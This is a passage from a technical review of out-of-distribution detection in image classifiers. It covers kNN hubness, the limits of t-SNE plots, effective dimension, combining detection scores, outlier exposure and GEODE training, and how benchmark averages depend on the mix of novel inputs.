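Ghosal and colleagues also prove a bound on how well kNN distances estimate the density of ID features. Let $\Delta$ be the true difference in average density between the regions they define as ID and OOD, and $\hat\Delta$ the estimated difference. With $N$ training features in $m$ dimensions,

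$$\hat\Delta\;\geq\;\Delta-O\!\left(\Big(\frac kN\Big)^{1/m}+\frac{1}{\sqrt k}\right)$$

For $k=10$ and $N=50{,}000$, the first error term is 0.014 in two dimensions, 0.43 in ten and 0.98 in 512. The guarantee is therefore almost useless in high dimensions, but it is only a lower bound, so detection can still succeed.

Novel inputs can still be detectable when distances concentrate. If ID distances barely vary, a small but consistent increase stands out, as when every coordinate shifts by 0.5. A nearest-neighbour detector has trouble when the increase is small even compared with that narrow spread.

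Ghosal and colleagues trained a DenseNet to compute each logit from only the features that contribute most to it. On CIFAR-100, the share of OOD images that kNN missed fell from 47.2% to 31.3%. Using too few features hurt detection, presumably because it discards differences between ID and OOD inputs. Because the training changed the features themselves, the improvement can't be attributed to dimension alone.

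### Hubs among the training features

In high dimensions, some training features, called hubs, are nearest neighbours of very many others, while antihubs are nearest neighbours of none. This effect, called hubness, matters for kNN detection because the score depends on the closest training features.

Salvy and colleagues explain it with a simple approximation. Two independent Gaussian vectors in many dimensions are almost at right angles, so by Pythagoras

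$$\lVert x-y\rVert^2\approx\lVert x\rVert^2+\lVert y\rVert^2$$

For any $y$, the closest $x$ tends to have a small $\lVert x\rVert$. Features slightly closer to the centre than the rest therefore become hubs, which are neighbours of points in every direction. Removing them turns the next most central features into hubs. Points spread evenly over a sphere have no hubs, even in many dimensions, because none is more central than another.

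The same approximation shows how a novel input can look too familiar. Suppose a hub has a length of 21. Its squared distance is about 953 from an ID feature of typical length, 22.6, but about 841 from a novel feature of length 20, even though fewer than one ID feature in 10,000 is that short. A kNN detector that doesn't normalize length could therefore rank the novel feature as more familiar than a typical ID one.

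Salvy and colleagues found the same problem in simulations with points on spheres of different sizes. They made two non-overlapping sets of points, yet in high dimensions points from the first set appeared closer to points in the second than the second set's points were to each other. All the standard measures they tested wrongly indicated some overlap.

They also measured hubness in the features of four image networks, using the five nearest neighbours of every image.

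| Network | Dimensions | CIFAR-10, top 1% | CIFAR-10, antihubs | ImageNet, top 1% | ImageNet, antihubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 10.4 | 21% | 12.6 | 20% |
| Inception-v3 | 2,048 | 9.0 | 22% | 5.7 | 20% |
| DINOv2 | 1,024 | 6.5 | 14% | 4.4 | 10% |
| DINOv3 | 4,096 | 9.0 | 24% | 8.0 | 20% |

*"Top 1%" is how many times more often than average the most frequent 1% of images appear as neighbours.*

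Without hubness, the top 1% would appear slightly more than twice as often as average, and fewer than 1% of images would be antihubs. Dividing each feature vector by its length, as the usual kNN detector does, reduced hubness but didn't remove it, because real features aren't spread evenly over the sphere and some remain more central than others. Averaged over all the networks and datasets, the top 1% went from appearing 8.8 times as often as average to 6.0 times, and the share of antihubs fell from 20% to 12%.

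It is less clear how much this harms OOD detection. *CORE* attributes kNN's failure on an ImageNet ViT-B/16 to hubness. The detector's AUROC was 0.448 with 1% of the training images and 0.370 with 10%, but 0.778 with all of them. The paper didn't measure hubness, and according to Salvy and colleagues, hubness doesn't go away with more data, so the recovery suggests that something else caused at least part of the failure. For example, the 1% subset has only about 13 images per class, so any $k$ above 13 forces the detector to measure the distance to an image of another class.

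### What two-dimensional plots lose

Many claims about where novel inputs land rest on plots made with t-SNE or UMAP. These methods compute the similarity of each pair of feature vectors, then arrange points on a plane to match those similarities as closely as possible. They mainly preserve close neighbours, so the size of a gap or the distance between two clusters in the plot needn't reflect the feature space.

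Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, made a t-SNE plot of two overlapping Gaussian clusters, then added one new point while keeping the others fixed. As they moved the new point steadily from one cluster centre to the other, its position in the plot jumped from one cluster to the other between 47% and 48% of the way. The original data had only two dimensions, so t-SNE can create an empty gap between overlapping clusters even when no dimensions are lost.

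OOD images showed the same behaviour. In a t-SNE plot of features from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, some texture images appeared inside compact clusters of deer, trucks and automobiles. In the original feature space, those images resembled both CIFAR-10 and other textures. A viewer of the plot would place them inside a class region, but their actual position was much less clear.

Liu, Ma and Zhong propose measuring how far a point moves in the plot when its feature vector changes moderately. In the three clusters they examined, this measure picked out the misplaced texture images with an average AUROC of 0.75. They also warn that t-SNE can break up data that has no clusters if its perplexity is set too low. Perplexity is roughly the number of neighbours t-SNE uses for each point.

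Plots can also hide real structure. In *High-Dimensional Latents Should Be Diagnosed Through Phase Structure* (2026), Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues reduced the 128-dimensional codes of handwritten digits to three dimensions by averaging blocks of coordinates. For one of their networks, the plot showed a shapeless cloud, yet a nearest-neighbour classifier using all 128 dimensions identified more than 90% of the digits correctly. The codes came from an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input, but the same can happen with a classifier's features.

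Plots of the first two principal components are easier to interpret than t-SNE or UMAP plots. Projection can shorten distances but never lengthen them, so two groups that are far apart in the plot are at least that far apart in the full space. Groups that overlap in the plot may still differ in the remaining dimensions. t-SNE and UMAP can distort distances in either direction, so both separation and overlap in those plots need to be checked in the original space.

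### Effective dimension

The calculations for 512 dimensions assume that ID features vary equally in every direction. If most of the variance is in a few directions, ordinary distances behave as they would in a much smaller space. For Gaussian features with variances $\lambda_i$ along the principal directions, the standard deviation of the squared distance from the mean, relative to its average, is

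$$\frac{\sqrt{2\sum_i\lambda_i^2}}{\sum_i\lambda_i}=\sqrt{\frac{2}{d_{\text{eff}}}},\qquad d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

The effective dimension $d_{\text{eff}}$ equals $d$ when all the variances are equal and falls towards 1 as one direction comes to dominate.

In Kamoi and Kobayashi's CIFAR-10 network, nine of the 512 directions held about 70% of the variance, so $d_{\text{eff}}$ is at most about 18. For Gaussian features, the relative spread of squared distances would then be at least 33%, compared with 6% for 512 equal directions. However, nine directions are just enough to separate ten class means, so they may mostly describe differences between classes, while the variation within each class is spread over many more directions.

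Yang, Kar and colleagues found similar evidence in their single-domain networks, most of which compressed ID features into about as many directions as there were classes.

These measurements count straight directions, but features can also lie on a curved surface. A circle spans two straight directions, but its intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it, is one. *Data Representations' Study of Latent Image Manifolds* (2023) found highly curved surfaces at the output layer of every network it tested. A residual score, which fits a flat subspace, can therefore accept many points that lie off the curved surface.

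A common way to estimate intrinsic dimension compares the distances to a point's two nearest neighbours, $r_1$ and $r_2$. In $m$ dimensions, the number of points within a distance $r$ grows as $r^m$, so $\log(r_2/r_1)$ averages $1/m$. The second neighbour is typically about 10% further than the first in ten dimensions, but only 0.2% further in 500.

Most studies that apply such estimates find that intrinsic dimension rises in a network's early layers and falls in the later ones. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, show that the early rise must be an artefact of the estimates. They prove that a layer can't increase the intrinsic dimension if it limits how much it can magnify a small change in its input, and almost every layer does. They also show that the estimators underestimate the true dimension by more as it increases, so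 a low estimate is weak evidence that the dimension is low.

Stretching may explain the artefact. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) points out that an estimator measures a surface stretched strongly along one coordinate as one-dimensional, so a layer that undoes the stretching seems to add dimensions. In convolutional networks trained on the paper's own artificial data, the estimate fell steadily with depth, without an initial rise.

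Schulte and Rügamer's result implies that the true dimension of the final features is no higher than that of the input images, so it could still be low. The true dimension concerns infinitely small distances, while a kNN detector works at the distances between actual training features. An estimate based on those distances may therefore describe how the detector behaves, even if it differs from the true dimension.

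The hubs that Salvy and colleagues found in real image features suggest that these features occupy more than a handful of dimensions, although uneven density can also produce hubs. They report that hubness depends on the intrinsic dimension rather than the number of coordinates. In their simulations, Gaussian data showed little hubness in four dimensions and clear signs of it in 32.

A low effective dimension helps some distance-based scores more than others. Ordinary kNN distance benefits because it gives little weight to directions in which features hardly vary. The Mahalanobis distance divides each deviation by the standard deviation in its direction, so all 512 directions count equally. For Gaussian features, the squared distance averages 512 with a standard deviation of 32, however small most of the variances are.

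Giving the low-variance directions less weight would bring the Mahalanobis score closer to the simple two-dimensional picture, and doing so improved detection of the novel classes in ImageNet-OOD. But it could also remove the signal the score uses to detect images from another domain. In the network trained on kidney tissue, the Mahalanobis score detected such images much better than kNN did.

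## Combining scores and retraining to move novel inputs

A detector misses a novel input when the input lands in a position the detector accepts. Two possible fixes are to add a second score that rejects that position and to retrain the network so that such inputs land elsewhere.

### When two detectors complement each other

In the 512-dimensional version of the worked example, softmax confidence caught every input at point C, in the gap, and none at point E, off to the side. The Mahalanobis distance caught 11% at C and 92% at E. A combined detector that flags an input when either score does would catch most inputs at both positions.

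Let $C_1$ and $C_2$ be the shares of OOD inputs that two detectors catch, and $C_{12}$ the share that both catch. Let $F_1$, $F_2$ and $F_{12}$ be the corresponding shares of ID inputs that they reject. The pair then catches and wrongly rejects

$$C=C_1+C_2-C_{12},\qquad F=F_1+F_2-F_{12}$$

If two detectors each reject 5% of ID inputs and their false alarms are independent, together they reject 9.75%. A good second detector therefore catches OOD inputs that the first misses but raises its false alarms on the same ID inputs.

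To keep the total share of ID inputs rejected at 5%, each detector can reject only about 2.5%, which makes both less sensitive. Suppose a score has a standard normal distribution on ID inputs, and novel inputs score two standard deviations higher on average. Used alone, the score catches 64% of novel inputs. Combined with one uninformative detector, it catches 53%, and with nine, 31%. The combined figures include novel inputs that the uninformative detectors flag by chance.

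A detector can add two scores together instead of applying a separate threshold to each. The table compares these two rules for independent, normally distributed scores, with 5% of ID inputs rejected in every case.

| Shift of the novel inputs | Better single score | Sum of the scores | Either alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 standard deviations in both scores | 44% | 68% | 54% |
| 3 standard deviations in one score | 91% | 68% | 86% |

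The sum catches the same share of novel inputs in both rows because it depends only on the total shift. It works best when novel inputs get slightly unusual values on both scores. When only one score shifts, the other adds noise, which is a milder form of the cancellation in Kaur and colleagues' combined detector. ID data alone aren't enough to determine which row applies.

### Combinations on real images

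In *COOD* (2024), Hogeweg, Gangireddy and colleagues trained a random forest to combine 19 scores for species classifiers. The scores included softmax confidence, neighbour distances, PCA residuals and feature length. They set the threshold to reject 1% of correctly classified ID images, rather than the usual 5%.

| Classifier | OOD images | Softmax confidence | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight broad groups of organisms | ImageNet, no organisms | 19.3 | 85.8 |
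| Norwegian vertebrates | ImageNet, no organisms | 55.3 | 94.6 |
| Norwegian vertebrates | Other Norwegian organisms | 57.7 | 91.3 |
| Norwegian vertebrates | Vertebrates from elsewhere | 28.7 | 65.7 |
| iNaturalist species | ImageNet, no organisms | 54.3 | 83.3 |

*Percentage of OOD images caught.*

Scores that did poorly alone sometimes contributed a lot when combined. Softmax confidence with a temperature of 2 was the best single score on average, but the forest for the broad-group classifier relied most on neighbour distances weighted by how much the neighbours' classes disagreed.

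The forest's training data apparently included other images from the same OOD sets, an advantage most detectors lack. The gains therefore show what a combination can do when developers already have examples of the OOD inputs they expect.

All 19 scores are computed from the same feature vector, so the classifiers' features must already have contained the differences the forest used. Like any single score computed from the features, the forest can't separate a novel input from an ID input with the same features.

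In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues tested combinations that use no OOD examples. They rescaled the Mahalanobis score and softmax confidence and added them. The sum beat either score alone on textures for some networks, but it had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or on the novel classes of ImageNet-OOD. ViM, which also combines features and logits, was no more consistent. *CORE*'s sum similarly helped on textures but hurt detection of novel classes that closely resembled known ones.

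Li and colleagues conclude that feature-based and logit-based scores often fail on the same inputs. That would explain the results on ImageNet-OOD, but the combined score could also do badly because it adds a poor score to a useful one. Counting the inputs that each score catches and the other misses would distinguish the two explanations.

### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in 2018, trains the classifier on auxiliary images from outside its classes as well as on ID images. The loss is

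$$L=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[-\log p_y\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{aux}}\Big[-\frac1K\sum_c\log p_c\Big]$$

Like Lee and colleagues' confidence loss, the second term is lowest when every class has probability $1/K$, which requires all the logits to be equal. If the biases are equal, the part of $z$ that affects the softmax output must then be zero. The loss therefore moves auxiliary images towards the origin or off to the side, in directions that don't affect the output, and it is equally low in both places.

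Softmax confidence catches inputs in either position, but distance-based scores may not. *GEODE* reports that, on CIFAR-10 with near-OOD test images, outlier exposure raised the AUROC of softmax confidence from 0.880 to 0.949 but lowered kNN's from 0.906 to 0.889.

The benefit depends on whether the network responds to unfamiliar test images as it does to the auxiliary ones. *GEODE* measured where both kinds fall in the feature space of an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, before any exposure. The auxiliary images came from ImageNet classes outside Tiny ImageNet.

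| Images | Distance from the overall mean, relative to ID | Cosine with the nearest class mean | Share of length inside the ID subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 1.000 | 0.958 | 0.981 |
| Auxiliary | 0.833 | 0.714 | 0.952 |
| Near-OOD | 0.836 | 0.719 | 0.953 |
| Far-OOD | 0.761 | 0.699 | 0.949 |

The auxiliary and near-OOD images match closely on all three averages. The study then grouped the auxiliary images by cosine and trained networks on each group separately to find out which images matter. The 13,035 images with a cosine above 0.85 gave a near-OOD AUROC of 0.945, slightly higher than the full set of 29,850 (0.941). Images between 0.7 and 0.85 gave 0.940, and those between 0.5 and 0.7 gave only 0.888.

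*GEODE* concludes that outlier exposure works by calibrating the boundary of the known classes, not by covering the space of possible outliers. The weak result for the lowest group is poor evidence for this, because that group had only 1,289 images. "Boundary" also describes the best group only loosely. In a fully collapsed ten-class network, the midpoint between two class means has a cosine of 0.67 with each, measured from the overall mean. Images in the best group have cosines above 0.85, so they point more clearly towards one class, and the ordinary network may confidently misclassify many of them.

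Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with similar auxiliary images and $\alpha=0.5$. Detection improved on most of six novel-class datasets, though not on handwritten digits, which look very unlike the auxiliary photographs. But accuracy on familiar classes with a changed appearance, such as blurred or noisy images, fell by more than 10%. Training had apparently made the network's predictions uncertain for a range of images that included unusual views of its own classes.

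Adding a reject class removes the need for equal logits, but its success still depends on the examples used to train it. Li and colleagues trained a network to separate keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the reject class. The network rejected bottles and cans, which resemble the reject examples, but failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

### Training on extra classes

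Giving auxiliary images their own labels forces the network to distinguish them from one another as well as from the known classes. To test this, Dietterich and Guyer chose 10 known and 10 novel classes from CIFAR-100. They trained one DenseNet on the known classes alone and another on the known classes plus the remaining 80. At test time, they took the maximum logit over only the 10 known classes.

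The extra classes raised the average AUROC over five random splits from 0.757 to 0.886. The second network needed features to distinguish many more classes, and some of those features probably also separated the novel classes from the known ones. A novel animal could also land in the region of one of the 80 extra classes, where the known classes have low logits.

The features became more specialized. Dietterich and Guyer counted a feature as active if it exceeded the 60th percentile of activations on known images. In the first network, each of the 384 features was active on roughly 20% to 65% of known images. In the second, five features were active on no more than 2% of known images, and 20 were active on at least 70%.

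Novel images still activated fewer features than known ones, so the extra training seems to have strengthened the signal from absent familiar features without replacing it. Distance-based detection hardly improved, with the Mahalanobis score reaching an AUROC of 0.588, compared with 0.540 on the first network.

The experiment doesn't separate the effect of more classes from the effect of more data, since the second network saw about nine times as many images. Because the splits were random, many novel classes probably had close relatives among the 80 extra classes. The gain could be smaller for objects unlike anything in the auxiliary data.

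### Larger models

The maximum logit, like softmax confidence, missed fewer novel inputs on larger networks with more varied pretraining. In Li and colleagues' tests, it missed 84.6% of ImageNet-OOD images on a ResNet-18, 80.4% on a ResNet-50 and 44.8% on the largest DINOv2 model. On textures, it missed 57.1% on the ResNet-18 and 34.4% on DINOv2. These networks differ in architecture, size and pretraining data, so the improvement can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

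Across 54 networks, the AUROC of softmax confidence rose almost linearly with ImageNet accuracy, up to about 75% accuracy. Above that, AUROC varied more among networks of similar accuracy and depended more on the pretraining data.

Larger models reduce the overlap between novel and ID features, but the scores still miss useful directions in the feature space. Li and colleagues tested six scores on each of twelve networks, and even the best score on each network fell short of the linear oracle trained on OOD examples.

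### Why tighter classes can help or hurt

Suppose a novel class deviates from a known one by $\delta$ in a direction where the known class has standard deviation $\sigma$. Detection in that direction depends on the ratio $\delta/\sigma$. If further training multiplies $\sigma$ by $a$ and $\delta$ by $b$, the ratio becomes

$$\frac{b\,\delta}{a\,\sigma}$$

Tighter classes make detection easier if $b>a$ and harder if $b<a$. The training loss measures the class spread $\sigma$ but not the deviation $\delta$. Suppose training shrinks $\sigma$ from 1 to 0.2, and $\delta$ starts at 4. If $\delta$ shrinks to 2, the ratio $\delta/\sigma$ rises from 4 to 10, which in effect widens the gap around the class. If $\delta$ shrinks to 0.4, the ratio falls to 2, because $\delta$ shrank by a larger factor than $\sigma$. Shrinking both by the same factor leaves the ratio unchanged.

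CenterLoss tightens classes by penalising the squared distance between each training feature and the centre of its class. *Don't Collapse Your Features*, whose finding against tight clusters was mentioned earlier, trained CIFAR-10 networks with and without this penalty. CenterLoss raised accuracy from 93.1% to 93.4% but lowered the average AUROC from 0.948 to 0.937. AUROC fell most on house numbers, from 0.937 to 0.916.

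The evidence is thin because the study ran the version without CenterLoss only once. That run beat all five runs with CenterLoss, which averaged 0.934 and ranged from 0.921 to 0.945, but this would happen one time in six even if CenterLoss had no effect. The result also doesn't isolate the effect on distances, because the detector was a small network that combined a Mahalanobis distance, a cosine and the entropy of the prediction, and it was trained partly on house numbers.

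The paper suggests that CenterLoss compresses the space between classes, but this explanation fits poorly with its finding that the ratio of between-class to within-class distance rose from 2.5 to 7.5. The paper also suggests that the covariance matrix becomes unstable when the classes are very compact. A third possibility is that training erased the differences between novel and known inputs, but the paper didn't measure where the novel features landed.

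Longer training also tends to tighten classes, but it had the opposite effect in *GEODE*. Extending ordinary training on CIFAR-100 from 100 to 400 epochs (passes through the data) raised near-OOD AUROC from 0.803 to 0.817 for softmax confidence and from 0.803 to 0.813 for kNN. *GEODE* attributes the gain to neural collapse, though longer training can improve features in other ways too. The two findings are compatible because a penalty on spread and longer ordinary training can change $\delta$ by different amounts.

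### Moving novel features towards the origin

GEODE, the training method that gives the paper its name, aims to place novel features near the origin without auxiliary images. Its artificial outliers are the shuffled ID features described earlier, and the loss pulls the length of each one towards

$$t=s^2\,\alpha\,r$$

where $s$ is its cosine with the nearest class mean, $r$ is the average length of ID features and $\alpha$ is usually 0.2. An outlier that points straight at a class keeps a fifth of the usual ID length, and one unlike every class goes almost to the origin. On CIFAR-10, a second term lengthens any ID feature that is shorter than average.

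With both terms, the near-OOD AUROC of energy rose from 0.876 to 0.923, while that of kNN fell from 0.906 to 0.890. As expected, logit-based scores benefit from short novel features. On CIFAR-100, the gains over ordinary training of the same length were about 0.002 or less, no larger than the variation between runs. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, softmax confidence and energy both performed slightly worse.

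*GEODE* contrasts this approach with PFS, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2025 and which trains on auxiliary images, pushing their features into the null space of the head. The paper compares the two by measuring how much of the features' squared length lies outside the null space, in what it calls the classifier's subspace.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | ID energy in the subspace | OOD energy in the subspace | kNN AUROC |
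|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.2% | 65.3% | 0.906 |
| PFS | 60.7% | 7.3% | 0.144 |
| GEODE, without the ID term | 94.2% | 93.0% | 0.911 |
| The same, with outlier exposure | 96.3% | 94.9% | 0.910 |

PFS raised the AUROC of softmax confidence to 0.938 but made kNN far worse than chance. *GEODE* explains the failure with a theorem. If ID features lie entirely in the classifier's subspace and OOD features entirely in the null space, the two are at right angles, so their distance is

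$$\lVert z_{\text{ID}}-z_{\text{OOD}}\rVert=\sqrt{\lVert z_{\text{ID}}\rVert^2+\lVert z_{\text{OOD}}\rVert^2}$$

Every OOD feature is then about equally far from every class. A kNN detector can still work, because it compares an input's distance to the training data with the distances typical of ID inputs. With the average lengths measured under PFS, 4.51 and 3.55, the formula gives a distance of 5.74. ID inputs in compact classes should be much closer than that to their neighbours, which would put the AUROC near 1.

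According to the paper, the outcome also depends on how tight the classes are. An AUROC of 0.144 means that OOD inputs were usually closer to the training features than ID inputs, and equal distances alone can't produce that. The PFS network also violates the theorem's assumption, since 39% of its ID energy lay outside the classifier's subspace. The cause of the reversal is unclear.

The other rows suggest that the share of energy in the subspace has little effect on kNN by itself. GEODE raised the OOD share from 65.3% to 93.0%, but the AUROC rose by only 0.005. Multiplying the table's shares by the average squared lengths gives OOD features about 12% more energy outside the subspace than ID features after ordinary training, and about 8% less after GEODE. The method therefore strengthens the signal near the origin but appears to remove a weak signal outside the subspace that other scores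 could detect.

### Whether any score wins throughout

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared scores on a VGG-13 convolutional network trained from scratch and a fine-tuned vision transformer. They used several training methods and four training datasets, including CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into broader groups. Their main measures reflect how often a detector accepts a wrong prediction across all thresholds. They identified groups of best-performing scores whose differences were not statistically significant.

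| Test images | VGG-13 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| ID, finding misclassified images | Softmax-based scores | Softmax-based scores |
| Near-OOD | Energy, maximum logit, NNGuide | GradNorm, kernel PCA |
| Mid- and far-OOD | NNGuide, fDBD, CTM | GradNorm, kernel PCA |

*Scores that recur in the leading groups. Membership varies with the training dataset.*

NNGuide, one of the most consistent scores on the convolutional network, is a hybrid that adjusts a logit-based score by similarity to nearby training features. CTM uses the cosine similarity between an input's features and a typical feature vector for each class. GradNorm uses the size of a gradient. Kernel PCA measures the residual from a curved surface instead of a flat subspace. No score led on both networks and at every distance.

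Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier relate the rankings to neural collapse. In the VGG-13 trained on Tiny ImageNet, features clustered tightly by class and the class means lined up with the head's weights. CTM and NNGuide did well on this network. They argue that OOD features in such a network fall in the angular gaps between classes. On CIFAR-100, the means and weights were less well aligned, and fDBD, which uses the actual decision boundaries, was also among the best detectors. The transformer was further from collapse, which is consistent with CTM's poorer results. But the comparison covers only two networks, which differ in architecture and pretraining as well as in degree of collapse.

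Removing low-variance directions before scoring also improved different scores on different networks. A single PCA subspace for all classes improved NNGuide and a version of CTM on the VGG-13. On the transformer, GradNorm and kernel PCA gained more from a separate subspace for the predicted class.

No training method was best on every test set either. The comparison included three methods that teach a network to estimate its own confidence or to abstain, and each was best on some test sets. Averaging 50 predictions, each made with random units disabled, made the best result worse on eight of nine test sets for CIFAR-10 but improved it on all nine for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

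### Benchmark averages as mixtures of positions

A test set usually contains novel inputs in several positions. If a share $\pi_i$ of them lies in position $i$, and a detector has an AUROC of $\text{AUROC}_i$ on those inputs, its overall result is exactly

$$\text{AUROC}=\sum_i \pi_i\,\text{AUROC}_i$$

The same weighting applies to the share of OOD inputs caught. The table uses the detection rates from the 512-dimensional example to show how the ranking of two detectors depends on the mix.

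| Test set | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| 80% in the gap, 20% off to the side | 80% | 27% |
| 20% in the gap, 80% off to the side | 20% | 76% |
| 20% in the gap, 20% off to the side, 60% near a class centre | 20% | 23% |

Neither detector changes between the rows. Softmax confidence catches 20% in both the second and third rows, so its result can't distinguish a test set full of sideways deviations from one full of inputs near class centres.

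Average results also depend on how the datasets are weighted. For CIFAR-100 classifiers scored by softmax confidence, *GEODE* reports a near-OOD average over Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-10 of 0.871 with outlier exposure and 0.819 with GEODE. In a breakdown by dataset, outlier exposure reached 0.999 on Tiny ImageNet, whose images come from the same source as the auxiliary ones, but only 0.774 on CIFAR-10, where GEODE reached 0.785. With scenes as the auxiliary images, outlier exposure scored 0.952 on Tiny ImageNet and 0.751 on CIFAR-10. Its large lead in the average came from Tiny ImageNet, the dataset that most resembled the auxiliary images.

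The mix of positions can't be inferred from a dataset's name or from labels such as near and far. In Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's CLIP measurements, when the training set was Tiny ImageNet instead of CIFAR-10, house numbers moved from the middle group to the far one, and two sets of scene photographs, iSUN and LSUN, moved from the middle group to the near one. Even two classifiers with the same training classes can place the same image differently.

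*GEODE* measured the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and found that near-OOD and far-OOD images had almost the same average cosine with the nearest class mean, 0.719 and 0.699, and almost the same share of their length inside the ID subspace. The far-OOD images were closer to the overall mean than the near-OOD images were. These figures are averages, and a dataset with half its images near class means and half in unrelated directions could have the same average cosine as one with every image in a gap. Identifying the mix requires measuring each image's length, direction and distance in the network under test.
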